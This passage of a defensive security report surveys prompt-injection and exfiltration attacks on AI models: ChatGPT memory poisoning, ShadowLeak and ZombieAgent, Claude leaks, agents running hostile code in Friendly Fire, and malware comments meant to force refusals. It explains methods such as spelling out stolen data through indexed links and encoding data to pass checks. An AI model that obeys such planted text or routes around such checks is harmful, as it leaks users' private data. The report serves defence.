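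Arntz does not report that any assistant followed the hidden instructions or that anyone paid. Hidden text sometimes never reaches the model, depending on how the mail software prepares the message. But a false task in a summary looks useful to criminals. Companies already lose money to emails that ask them to change payment details, and here the request would seem to come from the employee's own assistant.

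### When the answer contains code

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI assistant of a different bank, which the company uses for its own business and does not name. The bank's website treated parts of the assistant's answers as web page code instead of plain text. An attacker who could get code into an answer could do more than deceive the customer, because the customer's browser would run the code while the customer was logged in. This is an old kind of web flaw called cross-site scripting.

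The attacker's text could arrive in an invoice or in payment descriptions. Payment descriptions exclude some characters that web code needs, which would normally protect the website, but the model could put them back when it wrote its answer. Positive Security used two transfers of one cent each. In the published demonstration, the person using the assistant also repeated some of the instructions, so it doesn't prove that the transfers alone were enough. The code only fetched the user's email address, but the researchers believed that multi-factor authentication would have been the only barrier to such code taking the user's money.

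The bank fixed the flaw two days after the report by making its website display the assistant's answers as text. This reliably stops code in an answer from running, but it would not have protected bunq's customers, because the harmful part of Finn's answer was an ordinary sentence.

### What bunq may have changed

Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with bunq: giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions, restricting outside links and watching for unusual answers. They write that they and bunq then confirmed that the changes had resolved the vulnerability, but they don't say which of these remedies bunq had adopted. Willison complained about this omission in the tvissers thread. Without that detail, nobody outside the two companies can judge whether bunq blocked the attack method in general or only the researchers' example.

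Withholding the descriptions seems the most dependable remedy, because a model cannot follow text it never receives. Many questions do not require them. A question about grocery spending, for instance, concerns outgoing payments, so the software could leave out the descriptions of incoming ones. If the customer wants to see a description, ordinary code can insert it after the model finishes writing, as one Hacker News reader proposed. Withholding descriptions fails when the model needs them to answer, for example to find which payment from a friend was for the concert tickets.

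The advice to treat descriptions as data is harder to carry out, because labelling them as data makes the model less likely to follow instructions in them but does not rule this out.

Code can enforce a short list of permitted links, such as the bank's own help pages. A phone number would still get through, as it did in Gemini's summaries. Figueroa proposed checking summaries for phone numbers and urgent security language too. A bank could be stricter about this than Google, because its assistant has little reason to give out any number except the bank's own. Figueroa's other main proposal, to strip invisible text from emails, would not have helped bunq, because the text in that case was visible.

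Blue41 sells the last remedy, monitoring the assistant's behaviour. Its software builds a profile of the data an assistant normally uses, the tools it calls and the answers it gives, and flags departures from that profile. It might flag an answer that contains an outside link or leaves out information the assistant would normally show. Checking answers makes sense because bunq's filter missed a description that looked harmless until the model acted on it. But an alarm is of limited use if the customer has already read the message and typed in a password. Blue41 has published no figures on how many attacks its monitoring catches or how many false alarms it raises, and the filter's failure in the bunq test is not evidence that monitoring would have succeeded.

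## ChatGPT and Claude: stored memories and connected accounts

bunq's assistant worked with the records of a single bank. General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can reach much more of a person's life, because of two features. Users can connect the assistant to accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. The assistant also has a memory, in which it saves facts about the user for later conversations.

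Stored memories and connected accounts both make a successful injection worse. A connected mailbox supplies both private data and untrusted content. Memory contains private data even if the user hasn't connected any accounts, and an attacker who can write to it may keep control after the conversation ends.

### How a planted memory outlasts the conversation

A language model does not learn from a conversation as it goes along, so ChatGPT remembers that someone is a vegetarian by using a tool to save a sentence saying so. The software then adds that sentence to OpenAI's own instructions in every new conversation. According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, the feature is on by default, and ChatGPT may save things the user never asked it to remember.

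Suppose Leila asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page about sourdough. The page contains hidden instructions to save a "preference" about how the model should answer her, and the model follows them. A week later, she starts a new conversation about a rash. The web page is no longer in the model's input, but the saved preference is, alongside OpenAI's instructions. It will be included in every new conversation until someone deletes it.

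Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an attack that Johann Rehberger demonstrated in 2024. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to put an invisible image in each reply, with the conversation in the image's address. From then on, the ChatGPT app for Mac sent everything the user typed and ChatGPT answered to Rehberger's server, even in new chats. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 by blocking the images, but web pages could still plant memories.

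### ShadowLeak: a theft from OpenAI's own servers

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, demonstrates an attack on users who have connected Deep Research to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which took effect when the user asked for research on the day's mail. The agent found an employee's name and home address in another message and sent them to the attacker, and it could have sent other data from the mailbox. Radware expects the same method to work through connected files, calendars and chat messages, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

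The agent rejected the first, blunt attempts as malicious. Radware found it fairly easy to make the task look legitimate, but much harder to get the agent to open an unfamiliar address with personal data in it. The researchers then told the model to encode the data first, claiming this was for security. They believe this got past the browsing tool's checks because the encoded data looked like a harmless string of characters. The final version worked every time, though Radware does not say how many times it ran the test.

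In EchoLeak, the victim's browser requested the picture that carried the data, so the browser or the employer's network had a chance to block it. Here, the agent ran on OpenAI's servers and opened the attacker's address from there. The user saw nothing, and an employer's security software had no traffic to inspect, so only OpenAI could have stopped the request.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware did not explain the fix in its account of the flaw, but mentioned in its next report that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it was given.

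### HackedGPT: the second model that was meant to keep memories safe

In November 2025, the security company Tenable published seven flaws and attack techniques under the name HackedGPT. They concern a safeguard in ChatGPT's web browsing, which uses a second model, SearchGPT, to read pages. A hostile page can take control of SearchGPT, but it can't directly obtain the user's memories or conversation that way because SearchGPT has no access to them.

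However, SearchGPT's answer becomes part of the conversation, which ChatGPT reads before each reply. Tenable got SearchGPT to end its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which followed them when the user sent another message. Event titles had passed similarly from Gemini's calendar agent to its main model. A display fault in ChatGPT's website let Tenable hide the instructions from the user.

Tenable found three ways in:

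- **A comment under a blog post.** The user only had to ask ChatGPT to summarise the post.
- **A website that ChatGPT found by searching.** This was a zero-click attack. The researchers invented an obscure topic so that their site would come up, so the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could get into the results for a popular question.
- **A link with a question already filled in.** ChatGPT ran the question when the page opened, as Copilot did in Reprompt.

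An attacker could steal the user's memories and chat history through the requests the user's browser made for pictures. OpenAI's url_safe check was meant to block pictures from suspicious addresses, but it approved any Bing address. Bing's search results use Bing addresses that redirect to other websites. Tenable could not add stolen data to these addresses, so it got Bing to list a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT then displayed pictures from those pages in the order that spelled out the data. In one demonstration on the older GPT-4o model, a planted memory made ChatGPT leak data this way in every reply.

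OpenAI fixed only some of these flaws. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), Tenable reported the link flaw in April 2025, found that the first fix did not work, and heard about further changes on July 11. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists the memory flaw as unpatched. It records a full report on December 30, 2024, and six unanswered requests for updates by mid-March. When Tenable published the full set of flaws in November 2025, several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5.

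### ZombieAgent: spelling out the data

In September 2025, Radware reported *ZombieAgent*, an attack that gets around OpenAI's rule against altering web addresses, which was supposed to prevent another ShadowLeak. The attacker's email contains a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT spells out what it has found by opening these addresses one after another, without altering any of them.

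The instructions could arrive in an email or in a file the user shared with ChatGPT. They could expose data from connected accounts, saved memories and past chats. As with ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent the data out, although Radware also demonstrated a less reliable version of the attack that used images in the user's browser.

OpenAI had also tried to keep memory and connected accounts apart. Once ChatGPT had used a connected account, it could not use memory in the same chat, and it would not open an attacker's address that was stored in memory. Radware got past both restrictions:

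1. The user shares a file containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT has not used a connected account in this chat, so it can still save memories.
2. The file makes it save a rule to read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user sends a message.
3. In a later chat, ChatGPT reads the rule from memory and then opens the mailbox. OpenAI had blocked using memory after a connected account, but not the reverse.
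4. ChatGPT finds the addresses in the email, not in memory, so it is allowed to open them.

A second planted rule was for ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user mentioned, which gave the attacker more to steal later. Since the instructions were in an email, an attacker could presumably change them by sending another one. Without needing to extract any data, Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

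Radware also describes how the attack could spread. ChatGPT sends email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which emails the same instructions to those people. The attack would only work on recipients who had also connected ChatGPT to their mail and used it there, which would slow the spread considerably.

OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16, 2025, but Radware does not say how. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) described a new check. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise it tries another site or shows the user a warning. An address ending in Leila's diagnosis would fail this check because nobody has published that address.

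An attacker could still get data past the new check by first publishing a page for each letter and digit, then having ChatGPT open those pages in the order that spells out the data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that any fair-sized blog probably already has the 36 indexed pages this requires. Rehberger had described the trick in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that it remains possible. He suggests refusing to open the same address twice in one session, which would make it harder to spell out anything with a repeated letter, such as the name "Anna". The new check is still a large improvement, and OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with tighter limits on outside connections.

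### Can the model refuse to save a false memory?

Anthropic instructs Claude never to save commands word for word as memories. This helps against a stored order to visit a website, but not against a false fact about the user, which looks just like a true one.

In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, Rehberger tried ten times to plant false information in Claude's memory and succeeded five times. Claude suspected an injection or questioned whether to save the information in all ten attempts, including the five in which it went on to save it. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, but they show that a model can notice an attack and still carry it out.

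A planted memory can also stay inactive at first. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a single email plants a memory that takes effect only when the user later brings up a subject such as money or health. Someone who checked the assistant's behaviour right after reading the email would notice nothing odd. Rehberger advises people to review their saved memories regularly, and ChatGPT also offers temporary chats that don't use them.

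### The coffee shop that asked Claude for a name

Claude's web-reading tool had a rule much like OpenAI's. Claude could open an address only if it came from the user, a web search, or a page that Claude had already opened. When the tool appeared, Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quoted this rule and concluded that the tool in Claude's consumer app could not be used to steal data.

The last of the three permitted sources left Claude open to attack. On July 9, 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul published an attack on Claude's consumer assistant that used a website that looked like a coffee shop's. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that people saw the shop, but the site recognised Claude's requests and showed it a different page. That page told AI assistants to identify their user by following links, one letter at a time, to the right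 profile.

Each page had a link for every possible next letter. Claude was allowed to follow these links, and it chose the ones that spelled the user's name, so the server's log recorded the name letter by letter. Paul's server created the pages as Claude went along, so Paul didn't have to prepare a page for every name.

Paul obtained a name, a home city and an employer. White Cloud Security's *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that Claude inferred the city, Charlotte, North Carolina, from the fact that Paul had started a hackathon called Queen City Hacks. Deleting a home address from an assistant's memory may therefore not be enough to keep it private.

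Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links in the pages it opens. The tool can now open only addresses that come from the user or a search. Even if Claude treats the coffee shop's page as genuine, the tool will not open the next link, so the fix does not depend on detecting that the page is hostile.

The rule's drawback is that Claude can no longer go from a manual's contents page to its chapters. The rule also blocks only this channel, so an attacker who got enough pages into the search results might still be able to offer Claude a choice of letters, although Paul did not test that.

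### A safety issue or a security flaw?

Anthropic did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. It had initially denied that an earlier leak involved a security flaw.

In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described an attack on the sandbox in which Claude runs code. By default, the sandbox could contact only a short list of sites, mostly ones that distribute software. The list also included Anthropic's server, where customers can upload files to their accounts. The attack used a document containing instructions and the access key to Rehberger's own account. When the user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation as a file and uploaded it to that account. Each upload could carry 30 megabytes.

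Rehberger reported the attack on October 25. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. Rehberger objected: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On October 30, after Rehberger published the attack, Anthropic reversed its decision and blamed a process error.

The leak stayed open long after the argument about it ended. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed an attack stealing a loan document through the same upload route. Anthropic was still dealing with the file service when Oasis Security published another attack in March, according to Security Buzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data*. Rehberger had proposed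 a simple fix in the original post, which was to let the sandbox contact only the signed-in user's account.

OpenAI had made the same distinction. In May 2024 it closed Rehberger's first report of planted memories as a model safety issue, and it fixed the leak only after a second report showed data leaving. The label is partly justified, because nobody can patch a model's tendency to follow instructions the way they patch a programming error. But each of these leaks also depended on something an ordinary engineer could change, such as a list of approved sites or a rule about links. Calling the whole report a model problem makes it less likely that such an engineer will see it.

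In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate reward programme for safety problems, which accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent or leak data through it. The attack must work at least half the time. This requirement makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that works one time in ten would still succeed about a thousand times if sent in ten thousand emails.

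## Security tools that run hostile code or refuse to examine it

People who use ChatGPT or Claude usually want help with their own mail and files, and the model reads an attacker's text only incidentally. Companies now also use language models to look for flaws in program code, sort suspicious files and explain what malware does. These security tools have to examine what attackers have written, so companies can't protect them by keeping untrusted content away. Attackers can also test a file in private first, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation, because many security tools run on models that anyone can pay to use.

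In Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the security company's analysts described colleagues connecting AI models to the programs they use to take malware apart, sometimes letting the models run commands. The analysts asked how far to trust a model that reads hostile files, decides whether they are dangerous and may also control a computer. In the summer of 2026, one group of researchers got AI agents to run a program the agents were supposed to be checking, and another found malware apparently designed to stop an AI tool from giving a verdict.

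### Friendly Fire: a review that ran the attacker's program

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and check code and can run commands on the user's computer. Both companies promote them for finding flaws in open-source libraries, the freely available collections of code that most software depends on.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society and is often critical of AI companies, published *Friendly Fire* by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf on July 8, 2026. Milanov and Khlaaf copied geopy, a library for looking up map coordinates, and added several files, including a hostile program presented as the project's own security check. They then asked each agent to test the copy's security. The agents treated the program as part of the task and ran it without asking the user, which in a real attack would have been remote code execution.

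The attack worked on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and changed nothing for the other models.

Both agents were in a mode that approves most of their commands automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally needed the user's approval for every command and file change, so users could not start a large task and leave it unattended. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks any it classifies as risky. Codex has a similar mode called auto-review. The AI Now Institute describes its setup as "out-of-the-box". The researchers installed no extra tools, but The Hacker News points out that users had to switch these modes on.

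### How a hostile library could reach a reviewer

The attacker has to get the altered library onto the victim's computer, and Milanov and Khlaaf consider two ways this could happen.

The library's own maintainer might add the hostile files. In May 2026, news broke that the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, had planted an instruction telling AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected it and stopped, but some other agents did not.

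Alternatively, an outsider might break into a project and publish an altered version under its name. This is called a supply-chain attack, and one had hit the popular AI library PyTorch Lightning that spring. Many companies install new versions automatically. A careful company might have an AI agent check each update for such attacks first, but the check itself would start the attacker's program, without anyone opening the files and perhaps without anyone watching.

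### What the demonstration left out

The Friendly Fire demonstration ended once the program ran, and the researchers did not try to gain further control of the computer, reach other machines or escape from a sandbox. They published the attack files with a harmless program in place of the hostile one. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using the method on real victims.

The researchers repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but do not give the number of attempts or failures. The results show that four models could make this mistake, but not how often. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5, and the tests do not show how those would respond.

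In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, and in some runs Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency in them, but both models ran the program anyway. Claude had behaved similarly in Rehberger's memory tests, where it questioned a false memory and then saved it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained a prompt injection, neither model found one. Asking an agent to check for hostile instructions before it starts work is therefore weak protection.

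The AI Now Institute told both companies about the attack, although the attack fell outside their policies for reporting security flaws. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reports that neither company had answered a request for comment by publication. There was no patch because the attack depended on the agent's judgement rather than a particular programming error.

By August, Anthropic had turned auto mode on by default for subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, but Anthropic intended to change that too. In July, Friendly Fire was limited by the need for users to choose the risky mode themselves. That limit no longer applies to most individual subscribers.

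### Should defenders stop using AI agents?

Milanov and Khlaaf think organisations should keep AI agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. They argue that better models will not solve the problem, because a model cannot reliably distinguish untrusted data from instructions. They wrote a month after a White House executive order promoted AI-enabled defence, and urged governments to reconsider such plans.

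They recommend against letting any agent read untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems, if other software processes its output without checking it, or if anyone relies on that output for decisions about security or safety. The last condition would rule out almost every AI malware scanner, because a scanner's verdicts have little use outside security decisions.

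They do not think human approval is a good alternative, because people who have to approve hundreds of commands stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. The percentage alone doesn't show that users were careless, because most of those commands were presumably harmless. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands is poorly prepared to spot a hostile one, particularly if it looks like a routine security check.

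Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that training cannot remove the weakness, but he would still use AI for defence. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames the common practice of giving one agent untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with a classifier as the only safeguard. He would keep these three things separate.

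Mahammadli's conclusion fits the evidence better. Friendly Fire tested agents that could run a stranger's program, and did not test a reviewer that could only read it. Milanov and Khlaaf reply that sandboxes also have flaws, including two that researchers found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. That is a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, but an attacker would still need a second working attack to escape it.

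Doing without AI review is also a risk, because attackers will use AI whether or not defenders do. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect recent advances to favour attackers in the near term. Attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws faster, while defenders must also check alarms and coordinate their response across teams.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which is based on this concern, gave selected defenders early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Csernatoni and Pawlak's *Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe's Governance Gap* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute independently tested the model. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and was the first to complete a 32-step simulated network intrusion, though it struggled against a well-defended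 network.

Milanov and Khlaaf call the claims about AI's offensive abilities "yet-to-be-substantiated". This is the weakest part of their argument, because the institute's tests are the kind of outside evidence they say is missing. Their practical warning does not depend on this point, because a company can use a strong model to look for flaws in a library without letting the model run whatever it finds there.

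### GuardBreaker: a comment that asks for a refusal

At the end of August 2026, the Slovak security company ESET reported a trick that does not depend on the AI tool being able to run commands. It had found a malicious script in which a comment contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. Programmers write comments for human readers, and the computer skips them when it runs the code.

ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published on September 10, explains the apparent purpose. AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with such weapons. An AI tool examining the script may therefore refuse to continue because of the comment, and never assess the malicious code further down.

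The script belongs to UAC-0099. According to ESET's *MATCHBOIL*, the group has spied on Ukrainian government bodies, financial institutions and media since at least 2022, and sometimes gains access to networks for Sandworm, a Russia-aligned group known for destructive attacks. The victim receives an email with a link, downloads an archive and is tricked into opening the script inside. The script installs MATCHBOIL, a program that downloads further malware. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, calls the group "Russian state hackers", but ESET says only, with medium confidence, that the group is aligned with Russian interests.

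ESET inferred the comment's purpose from its content, since the person who wrote it has not been heard from. The inference is reasonable because the comment does nothing when the script runs, and UAC-0099 had already built checks into its malware for the tools that human analysts use. But it is evidence only of what the group intended. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that no public report names a model or security product that GuardBreaker defeated.

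### Earlier messages to AI analysers

Malware authors had been putting messages to AI tools in their code for more than a year by then. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment at the top, its author told AI tools that the script only calculated prime numbers and needed no analysis, but it contained no code for calculating them. Over the next 15 months, at least four other people or groups copied the comment word for word into nine unrelated scripts.

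In June 2025, Check Point Research described Skynet, a half-finished piece of malware with an embedded request to AI models to forget all previous instructions and report that the file contained no malware. Check Point's analysts gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The analysts, apparently unaware of FRUITSHELL, called Skynet the first attempt of its kind and predicted hundreds more.

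FRUITSHELL and Skynet both gave the model a false statement about the file, which a model can detect by reading the rest of the code. GuardBreaker triggers the refusal that safety training teaches models to give when someone asks about nuclear weapons, so it can work without misleading the model about the file.

Other attackers had used the same idea two months earlier. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) describes spyware that began with a long comment containing false system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. It was part of a supply-chain campaign that spread through Python packages, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The security company Socket said the comment targeted scanners that give a model the beginning of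 a file without marking it as untrusted. In a badly built scanner, the comment might confuse the model, make it refuse to analyze the file, or lead it to classify the file before reaching the malware.

ESET also mentions a cruder method, in which someone filled the start of a file with tens of thousands of copies of one short phrase, apparently to use up the model's context window before it reached the malicious part.

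Fetterman, who works for Cisco's research group Talos, gives the best available figure for how well such messages work. Talos collected 84 samples from four families of malware, and the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure is not an average across all techniques, and GuardBreaker is not one of the four families. Still, adding a comment takes no effort, so an attacker has little reason to leave out one that works about a third of the time.

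### How a refusal lets malware through

A refusal does no harm if someone notices it. It becomes dangerous when the software around the model treats it as permission. Suppose that Oksana works in the accounts department of a transport company, where a model examines every script that arrives by email. The programmer who connected the model to the mail system wrote something like this:

```
answer = ask the model whether the file is malicious
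if answer contains "malicious":
    block the file
otherwise:
    deliver the file
```

A script arrives with a comment like GuardBreaker's, and the model replies that it cannot help with weapons. The mail system delivers the script to Oksana because the reply does not contain the word "malicious". The programmer had not planned for a refusal, which classifies the file as neither malicious nor safe.

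Here the model needs no tools or access to private data, so removing them would not help Oksana. The Friendly Fire attack depended on the agent's ability to run commands. That attack endangers the computer that does the checking, while a missed file endangers whoever opens it later, who may be in a different organisation.

More cautious training would not fix both problems either. A model that stops whenever something looks suspicious is less likely to run untrusted code, but an attacker may also find it easier to stop with an alarming comment in the code. The model should be very cautious about running code but should read it readily. Developers can train for that distinction, but attackers will look for exceptions, so the rest of the system has to handle the model's mistakes.

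### Isolate the analysis

Fetterman's rule is that a tool should treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. This is the right aim, but no developer can guarantee that current models will achieve it, so a security team should decide in advance what a hijacked model can access.

The simplest arrangement for a code review is an agent that can read files but cannot run them. Such an agent will miss some information, because malware often hides its real code until it runs. For this reason, human analysts have long run samples on a separate machine that they can wipe afterwards. An AI agent can use such a machine too, as long as the machine holds no passwords or access keys and has no connection to the company's systems.

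Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs. A team tired of configuring may give the agent more access than the review requires, which would waste the work of setting up the sandbox.

Isolation protects the company's computers but does not make the agent's report trustworthy. A hostile program running on the analysis machine may be able to change the files the agent reads next or the report the agent writes. The system that receives the report should accept only a fixed set of verdicts and not carry out any instructions in the report. If the agent ran something unexpected, the team should discard the verdict, wipe the machine and start again.

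### Never count a refusal as a clean verdict

The fault in the mail system at Oksana's company is easy to repair. The programmer has to decide what a clean result looks like and hold everything else:

```
if the model or any other check reports malware:
    block the file
otherwise, if the model read the whole file
        and answered "clean":
    deliver the file
otherwise:
    hold the file for an analyst
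```

A script now goes to an analyst if the model refuses to examine it, if the result is an error message or an empty answer, or if the file is too long for the model to read in full. The length check matters because of the attacker who filled the start of a file with repeated text. Ordinary code can measure how much of a file it gave to the model, so this check doesn't rely on the model to report what it read.

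Holding files for human review takes time, and attackers can exploit that. ESET warns that they might steer AI tools towards actions that require review, simply to cause delays. For example, someone could overwhelm the analysts by adding a comment about nuclear weapons to thousands of harmless scripts. The company can limit this by running its other automatic checks on a held file before a person looks at it, or by trying the model again with the comments removed. Removing comments would not be enough by itself, because Skynet's message was in the program's data, not in a comment.

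The message can also help defenders detect the malware, because a script that installs an accounting program would not normally mention nuclear weapons. Talos searches for text aimed at AI tools to find new malware. Software can find a sentence that openly addresses an AI tool, but Friendly Fire's text passed for normal project material, and two models failed to recognise it even when the researchers asked them to look. Fetterman's claim that such text is always detectable because it must be readable is therefore too optimistic.

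False alarms are also possible. A company that tests AI products may keep a folder of hostile prompts, and an article about GuardBreaker may quote the comment. Such text should make a file more suspicious, but it is not enough to classify the file as malicious.

### Keep conventional detection beside the model

Conventional security software compares files with known malware, checks whether a website has a bad reputation and monitors what a program does when it runs. Comments in the code don't affect most of these checks. UAC-0099's script still has to download MATCHBOIL, regardless of the comment at the top, and software that monitors for suspicious downloads can detect this.

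Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Markovic that some of these methods may also be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET has a commercial reason to recommend conventional detection, since it sells it, but the advice is sound. To defeat two unrelated methods, an attacker needs two tricks that work in the same file.

Conventional tools also miss things. UAC-0099 has repeatedly improved MATCHBOIL's ability to detect analysts' sandboxes. Check Point Research used AI to analyze a different malware family because sandboxes gave an incomplete picture and reverse-engineering each new version by hand was slow.

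Rogue Authority's *A backdoor with a manual for AI* (2026) describes a case from December in which an AI model caught malware that a sandbox missed. A file posing as part of a Trend Micro security product contained a hidden backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. In an online sandbox, the backdoor contacted its server within seconds and began to upload data, yet the sandbox reported "No threats detected", so a company relying on it alone would have let the file through. Claude Opus 5.5, working as an agent on a separate analysis machine, took the file apart and found the backdoor. However, Claude also wrote the published account, and one success is little evidence of how often a model would catch what a sandbox misses.

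The backdoor contained 280 help entries written for an AI agent, apparently so that the attacker's own AI could operate it. Any model that analyses the file also has to read these entries. Because they address an AI and describe how to attack a network, a scanner might follow them or refuse to examine the file. It helps a defender only if it reports them as a finding.

Isolation can interfere with conventional detection. When Anthropic put its Claude Cowork agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), customers' security software could no longer see activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve records afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. A company that isolates its AI analyser should therefore run its conventional checks on a file before it enters the isolated environment, and install separate monitoring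 on the analysis machine.

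## Assistants taken over by other software on the computer

Many of the attacks on assistants began with an outsider's text that a model treated as a request. A program already running on the victim's computer can send commands to the assistant directly. In September 2026, security researchers showed that such a program could take control of Meta's Muse assistant on a Mac, and that a browser extension could take over AI features in five browser products. The commands arrived through a connection that the assistant reserved for its user or its maker, so the attacks would have worked even if the model ignored every instruction in emails and web pages. As in the Instagram takeovers, the ordinary code around the model failed to check who sent the commands.

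### A hidden setting in Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026. Muse can send email, fill in forms, book travel and buy things through accounts the user connects. It runs in Meta's cloud, on a separate virtual machine for each user. According to Waichulis (2026), in *Security Bite*, Meta promoted this setup as secure, and also promoted a monitoring system called Sentinel and rewards of up to $300,000 for reporting flaws. On September 17, Meta released a Mac app that can, with the user's permission, read local files, messages, notes and the calendar.

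Four days later Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who once worked for the US National Security Agency, published an attack on the app. It used the dictation feature. An undocumented setting on the Mac held the address to which Muse sent dictation, and any program running under the user's account could change it without special permission. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) describes the result:

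1. The attacker's program changes the setting so that dictation goes to another small program on the same Mac.
2. The user taps the microphone and asks Muse for something, such as moving a dentist's appointment.
3. Muse sends the dictation to the attacker's program, together with an authentication token. This is a string of characters that proves to Meta's servers that the user has signed in, and has nothing to do with the tokens a model reads.
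4. The attacker can add a request to the user's own, and Muse acts on both.

A filter for hostile emails would not catch the added request, because Muse receives it as something the user said. The token is more useful to the attacker, who doesn't have to wait for the user to dictate again. Wardle used it to read the account's chat history and give Muse orders directly.

### What the attacker inherited

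macOS keeps programs apart. An app normally cannot use the microphone or camera, or open another app's files and saved logins, unless the user allows it. This limits malware too, even when it runs under the user's account. But Muse asks for many of these permissions, and people who want a useful agent grant them. An attacker who controls Muse can use whatever the user has allowed it to do, and the Mac shows no new permission request. Wardle also warns that security software may miss the attack, because the commands come from a genuine Meta app.

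The attack also reached beyond the Mac, because the token gave access to Muse on every device signed in to the same account. On an iPhone with no malware on it, Wardle made the Muse app report the phone's exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send.

Meta's cloud protections still worked. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) explains that Meta stores the credentials for connected services away from the agent, and that Sentinel adds them only when a request leaves the virtual machine. An attacker who controls Muse might therefore never see the user's mail password, but they would not need it if they could tell Muse to search the mailbox. Sentinel has to approve such actions, which might stop some of them. In Wardle's tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them on its own.

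An employee can also connect a work mailbox to Muse, which would give an attacker access to that mailbox. Muse shows its user a record of what the agent has done, but Columbus found no such record for the employer's security team.

### Meta's reply

Wardle published without first telling Meta, saying that users should understand the risk and that publicity is often the fastest way to get such a flaw fixed. This gave attackers working code before a fix existed, but Meta patched the app within a day, much faster than Microsoft fixed the privately reported CoSnitch flaw. Meta removed the setting altogether, and Wardle confirmed the patch on September 22.

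According to Qureshi (2026), in *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent*, David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs called the flaw "a local privilege escalation attack, not a remote exploit" and the practical risk "quite low". Wardle had said it was trivial to turn Muse into "the ultimate backdoor" and urged people not to install it.

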